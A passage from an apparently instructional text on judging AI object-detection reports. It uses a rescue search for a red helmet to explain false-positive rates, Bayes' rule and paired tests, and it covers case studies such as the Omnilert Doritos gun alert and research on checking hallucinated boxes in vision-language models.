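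The settings must stay fixed throughout, including the model version, the reasoning mode, the image size and, for a detector, the threshold. The team chooses them beforehand using photographs from ten other places. If the software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a helmet 24 pixels wide shrinks to 6 and may be too small for the model to detect. This would show up as a low hit rate on the positive controls.

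Every trial starts a new conversation, and a program shuffles all 1,200 trials into random order, so if the company that hosts the model changes it partway through, the change affects all conditions about equally.

The person who scores the replies sees only their text and a code number, not the photograph, its label or the prompt. Otherwise a scorer who knows that a picture contains a helmet might accept "something red near the rocks" as a hit, but dismiss the same words as vague when there is no helmet. Some replies will repeat the question and so reveal the prompt, but they still won't reveal the label. The scorer follows a rule that the team wrote before the test:

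| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Gives a position for the requested object | Report |
| "Possibly a red helmet, lower left" | Report, marked as hedged |
| "No red helmet, but a red bucket, lower left" | No report |
| "A helmet, colour unclear" | No report |
| Refusal, empty reply or error | Listed separately |

The replies from the ten trial places will probably include cases that the rule doesn't cover. When Jiang and colleagues first inspected replies for Ghost-100, they found that their scoring had treated visible words such as "POLICE" as invented names. The team should fix such gaps during the trial and not change the rule once the real test begins.

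After the scoring, a program matches the code numbers to the labels and calculates a hit rate and false-positive rates for each wording. With 100 places, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The program also checks whether each position the model reports for the positive controls falls on the helmet. A model that reports a helmet at the lower left when it is at the upper right is correct that the photograph contains a helmet, but would send the rescuers to the wrong place.

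## What a false-positive rate says about one detection

Suppose the rescue team has tested its model and is now searching for a real climber. The model flags a red helmet in one photograph. The chance that this detection is correct depends on the model's hit rate, its false-positive rate, and how likely the photograph was to contain the helmet before the model analyzed it. All the numbers for this search are invented.

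### No errors in 300 controls

The team ran the neutral prompt on 300 photographs without a red helmet, each from a different place, and the model made no false reports. The measured false-positive rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. A model that averages one false report per 500 photographs would make none in 300 more than half the time.

If the true rate is p and the photographs are independent, the chance of n correct rejections in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

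(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the first equation becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05 = 3.00, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and here it gives 3/300 = 1%.

The shortcut works only when there are no errors. For k errors, the limit is the p that solves

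Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i photographs out of n. One error in 300 gives a limit of 1.6%, and three errors give 2.6%. These are one-sided limits. Many statistics programs print a two-sided interval instead, and its upper end for no errors in 300 is 1.2%.

Running the model 300 times on one photograph shows how much its answer varies on that photograph, but not how it responds to others, so the runs don't count as 300 independent controls. Suppose 5% of mountainsides have a patch of red lichen that the model always reports as a helmet, and it makes no other errors, so its true false-positive rate is 5%. A tester who picks one photograph has a 95% chance of getting a mountainside without lichen. The model would then be right in all 300 runs, and the formula would give a limit of 1%, a fifth of the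 true rate. Photographs of 300 different mountainsides would produce about 15 errors.

Photographs from the same place cause a milder version of this problem. The helmet test in the previous section also had 300 photographs without a red helmet, but they came from only 100 places. A common correction estimates how many independent photographs they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

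Here m is the number of photographs per place and ρ is the correlation between errors at the same place. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 photographs count as 150 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2%. With ρ = 1, they count as 100, and the limit rises to 3%. A test with no errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so a cautious tester would use 3%.

### Why most reports can be false

The team's drone photographs the search area, and software cuts the pictures into 2,000 tiles, one of which contains the helmet. Suppose the model's hit rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, about the highest rate still plausible after the clean test on 300 separate places. On average, the 1,999 empty tiles will produce about 20 false reports and the tile with the helmet will produce 0.9 true ones, so about 4% of the reports (0.9/20.9) will be right.

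*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer for a single report:

P(helmet | report) = P(report | helmet) × P(helmet) / P(report)

P(helmet) is the probability before the model looks at the tile, here 1/2,000. P(report) covers both ways of getting a report, a true one and a false one:

P(report) = 0.90 × 1/2,000 + 0.01 × 1,999/2,000 = 0.010445

The answer is 0.00045/0.010445 = 4.3%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90. The odds for any one tile start at 1 to 1,999, and a report raises them to 90 to 1,999, or about 1 to 22. A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence, but the helmet was so unlikely to be in any given tile that the report is still probably wrong.

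A report with a 4% chance of being right would be a poor reason to send a helicopter to that spot, but it can still be useful. The model has cut the number of tiles a person needs to examine from 2,000 to about 21, with a 90% chance that the helmet is in one of them.

For half the reports to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 1,999. With a hit rate of 90%, this requires a false-positive rate of 0.045%. By the rule of three, the team would need about 6,700 independent controls without an error to support a rate that low. The clean test on 300 photographs is consistent with a rate of either 0.045% or 1%, so the team can't use it to determine whether a report has a 50% or a 4% chance of being right.

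At the other extreme, a model that answers yes to every tile has a hit rate and a false-positive rate of 100%. For a model that answers yes to a random 30% of tiles, whatever they show, both rates are 30%. Both models have a likelihood ratio of 1, so after a yes the odds are still 1 to 1,999. LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes in the lamp experiment was likewise no evidence of a lamp. A detailed description, such as a scratched red helmet beside a boulder, also has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the model would give it just as often when there was no helmet.

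### Counting the same expectation twice

The tiles can start with different odds. Suppose the climber's phone last connected near a gully that covers 20 of the 2,000 tiles, and the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the helmet is there. Each gully tile then has a 4% chance of containing it, or odds of 1 to 24. A report in a gully tile raises those odds to 90 to 24, so the report has a 79% chance of being correct. The other 1,980 tiles share the remaining 20%, and a report in one of them has only a 0.9% chance of being correct. It is reasonable to treat the two reports differently because the phone signal is real evidence that the model didn't use.

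The calculation goes wrong if the team also puts the signal in the prompt: "The climber's helmet is almost certainly in this picture. Where is it?" Suppose this raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 30%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.30 = 3.2, and a report from the gully has about a 12% chance of being correct. A team that still used the ratio of 90 from its neutral test would put that chance at 79%, because it would be counting the phone signal twice, once in the starting odds and again through the model's higher rate of positive reports.

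The team can avoid this by leaving the signal out of the prompt and adding it afterwards. It could instead measure both rates with the prompt it will use. The calculation would then be correct, but in this example each report would be much weaker evidence.

Expectations from training can lead to the same mistake without any cue in the prompt. Suppose a model tends to report a helmet whenever it sees a climber, because climbers in its training photographs usually wore one. An analyst might find the report more believable for the same reason. To learn what the report adds, the team needs the false-positive rate for photographs of bareheaded climbers. If that rate is 60%, a report on a tile with a climber has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7, however rarely the model reports helmets on empty slopes.

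### Testing a leading prompt with McNemar's test

To find out whether a leading prompt really causes more false reports, the team can try both prompts on the same controls. Suppose it uses 100 photographs from different places, each with a red bucket and no red helmet. These are harder than ordinary tiles, so more errors are likely. The neutral prompt produces five false reports and the leading prompt produces 30, with three photographs in common:

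| | Leading: false report | Leading: no report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: false report | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Neutral: no report | 27 | 68 | 95 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

*McNemar's test* compares the two prompts using only the 29 photographs on which they gave different results. On 27 of them only the leading prompt produced a false report, and on two only the neutral prompt did. If the wording made no difference, each of the 29 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 27, in either direction, is

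p = 2 × [C(29, 0) + C(29, 1) + C(29, 2)] / 2^29 = 2 × (1 + 29 + 406) / 536,870,912

which is about 0.0000016. Many programs use an approximation instead, (27 − 2)²/(27 + 2) = 21.6, where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The increase is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 34.

Almost any test would detect such a large difference. Pairing matters more when the effect is small. If the leading prompt had produced 12 false reports, four of them on photographs where the neutral prompt also failed, the split would be 1 to 8 and McNemar's test would give p = 0.04. Comparing 5% with 12% without pairing would give p of about 0.08. Pairing helps because both prompts are tested on the same difficult photographs.

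A VLM that chooses its words partly at random may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. These changes are equally likely in both directions, so they don't create a false difference between prompts, but they can hide a small one. As in the stapler example, a tester would also need hit rates under both prompts to tell whether the VLM became worse at discriminating or more ready to say yes.

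### The best match among many

A detector compares the target with many positions in a picture, and the user sees only the best matches. Suppose it scores 1,000 positions, and that where there is no helmet the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. At a position chosen in advance, a score above 3.2 would be impressive, because noise produces one only about 0.07% of the time. But the highest of 1,000 such scores averages about 3.2. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 3.2 is

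1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1,000 ≈ 50%

The average highest score is about 2.5 for 100 positions and 4.9 for a million. To keep the chance of any false match among 1,000 positions at 5%, the user would need a threshold of about 3.9. Neighbouring positions in a real picture overlap, so their scores are related and the effect is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest.

The same thing happens across the 2,000 tiles. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of no false reports from the empty tiles is about two in a billion, so the search is almost certain to produce at least one report whether or not the helmet is on the mountain. A message to the family that the AI "found a red helmet" somewhere in the search area would have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

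An analyst can also search one picture repeatedly, trying different prompts, crops or thresholds until one produces a detection. With a 1% false-positive rate per try, the chance of at least one false detection in ten tries is 9.6% if the errors are independent, and between 1% and 9.6% if they tend to occur together. A rate measured with one try per control doesn't apply to such a search, so each control needs the same ten tries as the real photograph.

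### Einstein from noise

Choosing the best matches can also make noise look like the target. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers reconstruct a molecule's structure from many very noisy images. They often align each image with a template, a picture of what they expect to see, and then average the aligned images. In 2013 the structural biologist Richard Henderson warned that this procedure can reproduce the template from images that contain only noise. The effect is called "Einstein from noise" because a well-known demonstration used a portrait of Albert Einstein as the template.

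*Einstein from Noise* (2024), a mathematical study of the effect, breaks the procedure into three steps. A program finds the shift at which each image of pure noise correlates best with the portrait, shifts the image by that amount, and then averages all the shifted images. The average resembles Einstein. If the images were averaged without being shifted, the noise would cancel out and the average would approach a blank picture.

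The earlier figure of 3.2 helps explain why. Suppose each noise image has 1,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,000 possible shifts. Suppose also that the portrait is scaled so that its correlation with the noise at any one shift is a standard normal score, and that the scores at different shifts are independent. The best shift then has an average score of 3.2, so each aligned image contains a faint copy of the portrait, with a typical strength of 3.2/√1,000, or about 0.1 per pixel. Nobody could see the copy in a single image, where the noise is ten times stronger, but it is in the same position in every image. Averaging therefore preserves it, while the rest of the noise shrinks by the square root of the number of images. After 10,000 images, the remaining noise is about 0.01 per pixel, and the portrait is ten times stronger than the noise.

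More data therefore makes the false picture clearer. Yin and Ling (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* for a model closer to cryo-EM, in which the program rotates sets of points instead of shifting images. With pure noise, the average result kept the template's main directions (its singular vectors) but could stretch or shrink the template along them. The bias remained when the data contained a weak real signal. For templates with enough independent dimensions, the signal changed the average result only in proportion to the square of its strength, so a signal a tenth as strong would have about a hundredth of the effect.

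In practice, researchers often repeat the alignment with an updated template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the mathematics to a method that does this, and also describes the effect's prominent role in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule.

Cryo-EM researchers developed a negative control for a related problem, in which repeated processing reinforces noise and makes a structure look more detailed than the data justify. In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan, Henderson and colleagues (2013) replaced the fine detail in the images with noise and processed them again. Any fine detail that still appears must come from the processing. They noted that researchers had been reluctant to use the two main methods of avoiding the problem because both give lower estimates of the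 resolution.

These results don't apply directly to an object detector, because it doesn't average its detections, but it does select them. If the team keeps the 20 tiles that best match "red helmet", those tiles will tend to look like red helmets even if none contains one, because the software has discarded the tiles that don't. Any resemblance a reviewer sees is partly a result of that selection and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The reviewer can still add evidence by noticing something the software missed, such as the red patch continuing across the next rock.

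### False alarms from home cameras

Some home-security cameras now send a written description instead of a motion alert. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, collected some of their mistakes. A Wyze camera told a woman in Houston that her neighbour's house was on fire, when it had filmed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car. A Ring camera on Long Island reported a dark-coloured bear that turned out to be a raccoon. A Blink camera in Florida mistook a girl's reflection in a glass door for someone outside, which frightened her aunt. It later reported the aunt as a brown bear when she was sweeping in brown clothes.

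These anecdotes don't provide an error rate, because they don't include a count of the correct alerts. Wyze told the newspaper that its descriptions are usually accurate, which could well be true. Fires are so rare that even a very accurate camera would give mostly false fire alerts. Suppose a camera describes 50 clips a day and wrongly reports a fire in one clip out of 10,000. It would send about 1.8 false fire alerts a year, and a million of these cameras would send 5,000 a day. If a house in view catches fire once in 300 years and the camera detects 90% of such fires, about one fire alert in 600 would be true.

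The known causes are misread objects, such as brake lights and a raccoon. The story doesn't describe the prompts the cameras' models receive, so the mistakes aren't evidence that a prompt led to a false report.

### The gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a false alarm led police to draw guns on teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera footage for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

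Taki Allen, then 16, told The Baltimore Banner that the police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a Doritos bag. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* quotes the state's inspector general for education as saying that the system reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. Either way, the system misread something that was in the picture. None of the accounts mentions a text prompt, so this case isn't evidence of a prompt effect either.

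People disagreed about the image too. Omnilert's reviewers thought it showed a gun and forwarded it, while the district's safety staff cancelled the alert. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips. Four students sued the schools, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their complaint puts the alert's confidence rating at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't mean there was a 90% chance of a gun, because so few people on camera at a school carry one.

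The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as 99% of the alerts being false positives. The Banner's wording doesn't support that, because an alert might not require the police even if the system had detected something shaped like a gun, such as a toy. The security director of nearby Charles County, which also uses Omnilert, told the Banner that his district had not had any false positives. He also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count those alerts as false.

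Both percentages are shares of alerts, so neither is a false-positive rate, which is the share of gun-free images that set off an alert. That rate may be tiny. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. The district reported more than 7,000 cameras, so if he is right, each camera gives a false alert about once every 19 months on average. If each one analysed a frame every second for ten hours a day, the rate would be about one false alert per 21 million frames.

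Omnilert told WMAR-2 that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That can justify many false alerts, but how many depends on what people do with them. Acting on an alert makes sense when

P(gun) × cost of missing a gun > P(no gun) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a gun is 10,000 times worse than looking at a picture needlessly, an alert with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right is worth reviewing. Sending armed police to a group of teenagers over a false alert is far more dangerous than a needless review. If missing a gun is 20 times worse than sending police needlessly, the alert should have at least a 1-in-21 chance of being right, or about 5%, before the police set out. Fewer than 1% of alerts require the police, so an unreviewed alert would not meet that threshold, and an alert that three officials had cancelled would be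 even weaker evidence of a gun.

A low threshold also can't help a system detect a gun hidden from every camera. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

At Kenwood, the principal received the alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

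## Checking a reported detection

The rescue team's model has flagged a tile, and by the last section's figures the report has a 4.3% chance of being correct. A further check can raise or lower that chance. How useful the check is depends on how often it would confirm a false report.

### When two checks are better than one

Suppose two checks each have a false-positive rate of 10%. The chance that both report a helmet in an empty tile is

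P(both) = P(first reports) × P(second reports, given that the first has)

If two checks each have a false-positive rate of 10% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of empty tiles. Now suppose that 8% of empty tiles contain something red and round that always causes a false positive in both checks, and that on the other 92% each check independently gives a false positive 2.2% of the time. Each check still has a false-positive rate of 10%, but both are wrong on 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² = 8.0% of empty tiles.

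If each check also finds 90% of real helmets, independently of the other, both find 81% of them. Two positive answers would have a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.01 = 81 if the errors were independent, but the shared look-alikes reduce it to 0.81/0.080, or about 10. One positive answer already had a ratio of 9, so the second check added almost no evidence. Requiring two positive answers also lowers the hit rate from 90% to 81%, so the team misses more real helmets.

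The team therefore needs the second check's false-positive rate on the negative controls that the first system got wrong, rather than its overall false-positive rate. If the first system makes 30 false reports and the second check confirms 24 of them, its false-positive rate on those controls is 80%, however well it does on other photographs.

The common checks differ in which errors they share with the original report:

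| Check | Error it can expose | Error it would probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | A report caused by a leading prompt | A learned association or a look-alike |
| Forced choice | A general readiness to say yes | A look-alike that beats the other option |
| Request for a box | A report that points to bare ground | A box around a look-alike |
| Crop at higher resolution | Detail lost when software shrank the picture | A resemblance that survives enlargement |
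| Second model | A fault peculiar to the first model | An association both models learned |
| Human reviewer | Many errors that models share | A resemblance that also fools people |

### Asking the same model again

A neutral question, such as "Is there a red helmet in this photograph?", should go into a new conversation, because in the old one the model's earlier answer is part of the prompt and creates another expectation. For an early-fusion detector, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the search with sink tokens or with the names of things visible in the picture.

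Repeating a question can reveal an unstable answer, but it misses errors that the model repeats. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, asked VLMs to draw a box around a described object that was always in the picture. They then asked again with seven variations, including shifting the picture, adding noise and sampling a new answer. For four Qwen models, between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place all seven times, so a consistency check would have accepted them.

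A forced choice removes a general bias towards answering yes, as in the lamp experiment, but the tile may contain neither option. The team could instead show the model the flagged tile beside another one and ask which is more likely to contain a red helmet. If neither does, the model will still pick the flagged tile about half the time by chance. If the flagged tile contains a red bucket, the model could pick it over 20 different tiles in a row, so a long run of picks shows only that something in the tile resembles a helmet.

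A crop helps most when the software shrank the photograph before the model analysed it. The crop has to come from the original file. An AI tool that enlarges a picture by inventing detail could add the helmet itself, much as Gemini's edited photograph gained a broken coil. Cropping also removes the surrounding scene, which can weaken a false expectation but can remove the clues that show an object is a bucket. The false-positive rate measured on whole tiles doesn't apply to crops, so the team should also crop and enlarge red objects from its negative controls.

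### Why a box is not a second witness

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once it has written "red helmet", it generates the coordinates to follow text that already says there is a helmet. A separate request for the box also presupposes the helmet. If the model supplies a box for 98% of its true reports and 95% of its false ones, getting a box has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which barely changes the odds that the report is true.

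The box is still useful because it shows a person or a second model where to look. If it surrounds bare rock, the team can reject that detection. A detailed description can help in the same way, but confirming one detail doesn't confirm the others. If the model reports a scratched red helmet beside a grey boulder, finding the boulder doesn't show that the helmet is there.

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether teaching models to draw boxes around objects makes them invent fewer objects, as researchers had hoped. They trained VLMs with and without two exercises, one matching descriptions to boxes and the other writing captions with a box for each object. The best model trained on both placed 74% of its boxes correctly on a standard test. But on photographs from Objects365, a collection outside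 the training data, these models invented objects about as often as models trained without the exercises. Absent objects made up 12.3% to 16.7% of the objects in their captions, compared with 12.4% to 15.8% for the models without the exercises.

Asking the trained models to include boxes in their captions helped slightly. On Objects365, the share of absent objects in the captions fell by up to 2.4 percentage points, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present. In one failure, a model described a woman who was not in a painting and drew a box for her. In another, it correctly placed a box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant. Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on less data than many other teams, so more training with boxes might have had a larger effect.

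### Long lists and single requests

A newer model also drew many boxes for absent objects when the prompt asked for a long list. Cui and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to find every instance of all 80 COCO classes in 200 photographs. It returned 2,337 boxes, of which 61.5% were hallucinated, or about seven per photograph. The 61.5% is a share of boxes, so it doesn't show how often the model would report an absent object if asked only about that object.

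The test checked an existing warning signal, *multi-token localized attention* (MTLA), which measures how much attention the model gives to the part of the picture inside a box as it writes the box's coordinates. Low attention suggests a hallucinated box. MTLA had an AUC of 0.886 on the 80-class task, close to the 0.890 its developers had reported. When the model had to find one described object, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.61, barely better than chance.

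One reason is that most wrong boxes in the single-object test surrounded another real object or had the wrong size. A model that draws a box around the wrong dog may give that dog plenty of attention. Another reason is that a single box has no list position to help predict whether it is hallucinated. In long lists, later boxes were more often hallucinated, and position alone had an AUC of 0.834. When the researchers compared only boxes at similar positions, MTLA's AUC was 0.771.

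Neither test covers a single request for an absent object. If the model puts the "helmet" box around a red bucket, attention inside the box would probably be high and MTLA would miss the error. MTLA might be more likely to catch the error if the box were on bare ground.

### A prediction made before the box

Cui and colleagues propose a different signal for boxes on the wrong object. Just before a VLM writes its coordinates, its internal activity already contains some information about where the box will go. For each VLM, they fitted a simple linear formula that predicts the model's own box from this activity, using about 2,000 examples with no correct answers attached. The *self-prediction residual* measures how far the two boxes disagree:

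u = 1 − IoU(predicted box, written box)

u is 0.67 if the boxes share a third of their combined area, and 1 if they don't overlap. In three models, 39% to 47% of the predicted boxes were correct, compared with 85% to 88% of the written boxes. The predicted box therefore can't replace the written one, but a large disagreement between them is a reason to check the written box.

The researchers combined u with a second score g, which estimates how much the box would change if the picture shifted or the model sampled another answer:

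suspicion = standardised g + 0.5 × standardised u

Standardising puts the two scores on the same scale. On 1,200 descriptions and six VLMs, they measured what a reviewer would catch by checking the most suspicious fifth of the answers:

| Ranking | Boxes on the wrong object caught | All wrong boxes caught |
|---|---|---|
| g alone | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| g with the residual | 60.7% | 52.4% |

Reviewing a random fifth of the boxes would catch 20% of the errors. The residual mostly changed which errors the reviewer would find. Across the six models, the reviewer would find 42 more boxes on the wrong object and 41 fewer errors of other kinds. This trade-off is good for a robot that must pick up the right cup and can tolerate a loose box, but less good for a surgeon who needs an exact outline.

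The signal adds little running time (three models took 1.00 to 1.13 times as long as normal), but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't usually provide. It also works poorly on small targets. The predicted box is typically off by 7% to 8% of the image's side, and the method helps little when the target is less than twice as wide as that error. A helmet 24 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, for example, takes up only 0.6% of the width. On targets below that size limit in two other image collections, adding the residual lowered the overall AUC by about 0.03.

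The main tests only used targets that were present, which is a more basic limit for checking fabricated detections. When the written box was on the wrong object, the predicted box tended to shift towards the right one. If the helmet is absent, there is no right location to shift towards, and both boxes might land on the bucket.

### Asking a second model

A second model can avoid errors that come from the first model's particular training. Cui and colleagues compared this check with asking the same model again about a slightly shifted picture. Both require one extra answer. The table gives the AUC for detecting boxes on the wrong object from the disagreement between the two answers:

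| Model under test | Same model, shifted picture | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.804 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.710 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.751 | 0.863 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 0.734 | 0.810 |

The second model was Qwen3-VL-8B, or Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Qwen3-VL-8B was being tested. Some of the advantage may come from the second model's accuracy and not just its independence. A weak second model, a small version of Grounding DINO, improved the AUC of the score g by only 0.001.

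Asking a second model every time roughly doubles the computation. The researchers also tried asking it only when the suspicion score was high. They set the threshold so that 30% of the training examples exceeded it, but 36% to 41% of the test items did. This method therefore used an average of 1.36 to 1.41 answers per item, and the AUC rose by 0.018 to 0.030.

Such a policy never sends the second model an error that looks safe, though the second model would have missed many of those errors anyway. For three of the models, 74% to 86% of the errors in the less suspicious half of the answers were on items that at least one other model also got wrong. Some of these errors come from faulty labels rather than failures of vision. When the researchers compared their test with a later review of its answer key, about a third of the models' errors in the reviewed part were on items with faulty labels,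 so several models that give the same "wrong" answer may all be right.

A team that uses two models should compare the models' answers itself. If it pastes one model's result into the other's prompt, as in MissingBench's simulated detector, that result creates an expectation and the second answer is no longer independent.

### Sending selected answers back for review

In September 2026, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng tested selective review on questions about an object's colour, number, location or state. The reviewer was the same VLM with a new prompt. Their models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Qwen3-VL-30B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers. The researchers recorded the router's 6,144 probabilities, one for each expert, for the word that names the target. They then trained a classifier to predict from these probabilities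 whether the target was absent.

When the classifier predicted that it was present, the model's ordinary answer stood. Otherwise, the model received the question again with an instruction to verify that the target was there and to state clearly if it was not. The test used 120 pairs of photographs from a collection called GQA-Inpaint and 115 pairs from another, OBER, with the target removed from one photograph in each pair. Qwen answered each question five times and gave this share of correct answers:

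| Photographs | Ordinary answer | Review every answer | Review selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint, target absent | 37.2% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| GQA-Inpaint, target present | 96.3% | 89.3% | 95.5% |
| OBER, target absent | 66.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| OBER, target present | 100.0% | 94.8% | 95.3% |

On GQA-Inpaint, selective review raised overall accuracy from 66.8% to 89.0%, compared with 86.3% when everything was reviewed. If wrong answers about absent targets count as false positives and wrong answers about present targets count as misses, d' rose from about 1.5 to 2.6. The model therefore got better at telling present targets from absent ones, which is more than just becoming more willing to answer "absent". Gemma 4 26B, the other model in the study, improved from 80.0% to 93.4%.

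The gate sent half of the GQA-Inpaint photographs to review, which is the ideal share because half lacked the target. With the same threshold, it sent 84% of the OBER photographs, including more than two thirds of those that contained the target. On OBER, the gain over reviewing everything was only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using such a gate on new photographs requires labelled examples to reset its threshold.

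Most of the remaining false answers had already been through review. On GQA-Inpaint, Qwen still gave 105 wrong answers about absent targets. The gate missed only one of the 120 photographs, which accounts for at most five of these answers, so the model invented at least 100 after being explicitly told to check. On OBER, all 24 remaining wrong answers came after that instruction. Better selection of photographs for review can't fix these errors, because the model repeated its mistake when it checked.

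Review also made some correct answers wrong. When the gate wrongly sent photographs with a visible target to review, Qwen changed 32 of its 405 correct answers to wrong ones (7.9%), and Gemma changed 15 of its 188 (8.0%). The prompt that only asked for a careful look caused fewer of these errors in both models, but it also helped less.

### How a report influences a human reviewer

A person can recognise a red bucket that every one of the team's models mistakes for a helmet. But opening a picture already labelled "red helmet, 90%" suggests the answer to the reviewer. They know from the label what to look for, the box draws their attention to the most helmet-like spot, and the score makes doubt seem unreasonable. They may then accept weaker evidence or mistake a shadow for a strap.

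Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how AI suggestions influence radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

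These figures compare good suggestions with bad ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The radiologists were also grading images, not deciding whether an object was there. Still, the drop among very experienced readers suggests that expertise reduces the influence of suggestions without removing it.

A reviewer can reasonably give some weight to the AI's report, but the team should not then treat the reviewer's yes as separate evidence. Suppose a blinded reviewer, who doesn't know which tiles the model flagged, accepts 90% of its true reports and 10% of its false ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose that seeing the report first raises these rates to 95% and 40%, which lowers the ratio to 2.4. A yes from the blinded reviewer raises the chance that the model's report is correct from 4.3% to 29%, but a yes from a reviewer who saw the report first raises it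 only to about 10%.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's result at the start with showing it after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. Answering first therefore suits a team that wants an independent check. A team that mainly fears missing a helmet may prefer to show the AI's box first, since a person can easily overlook a few red pixels in a large photograph.

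The rescue team can get some of the benefits of both blind review and the model's report. It can mix its 21 or so flagged tiles with unflagged ones and a few that contain a planted helmet, all cut to the same size and shown without boxes or scores. The reviewer writes down what each tile shows before seeing the model's report. If the reviewer then changes a no to a yes, the team should keep both answers and count only the first as independent of the model.
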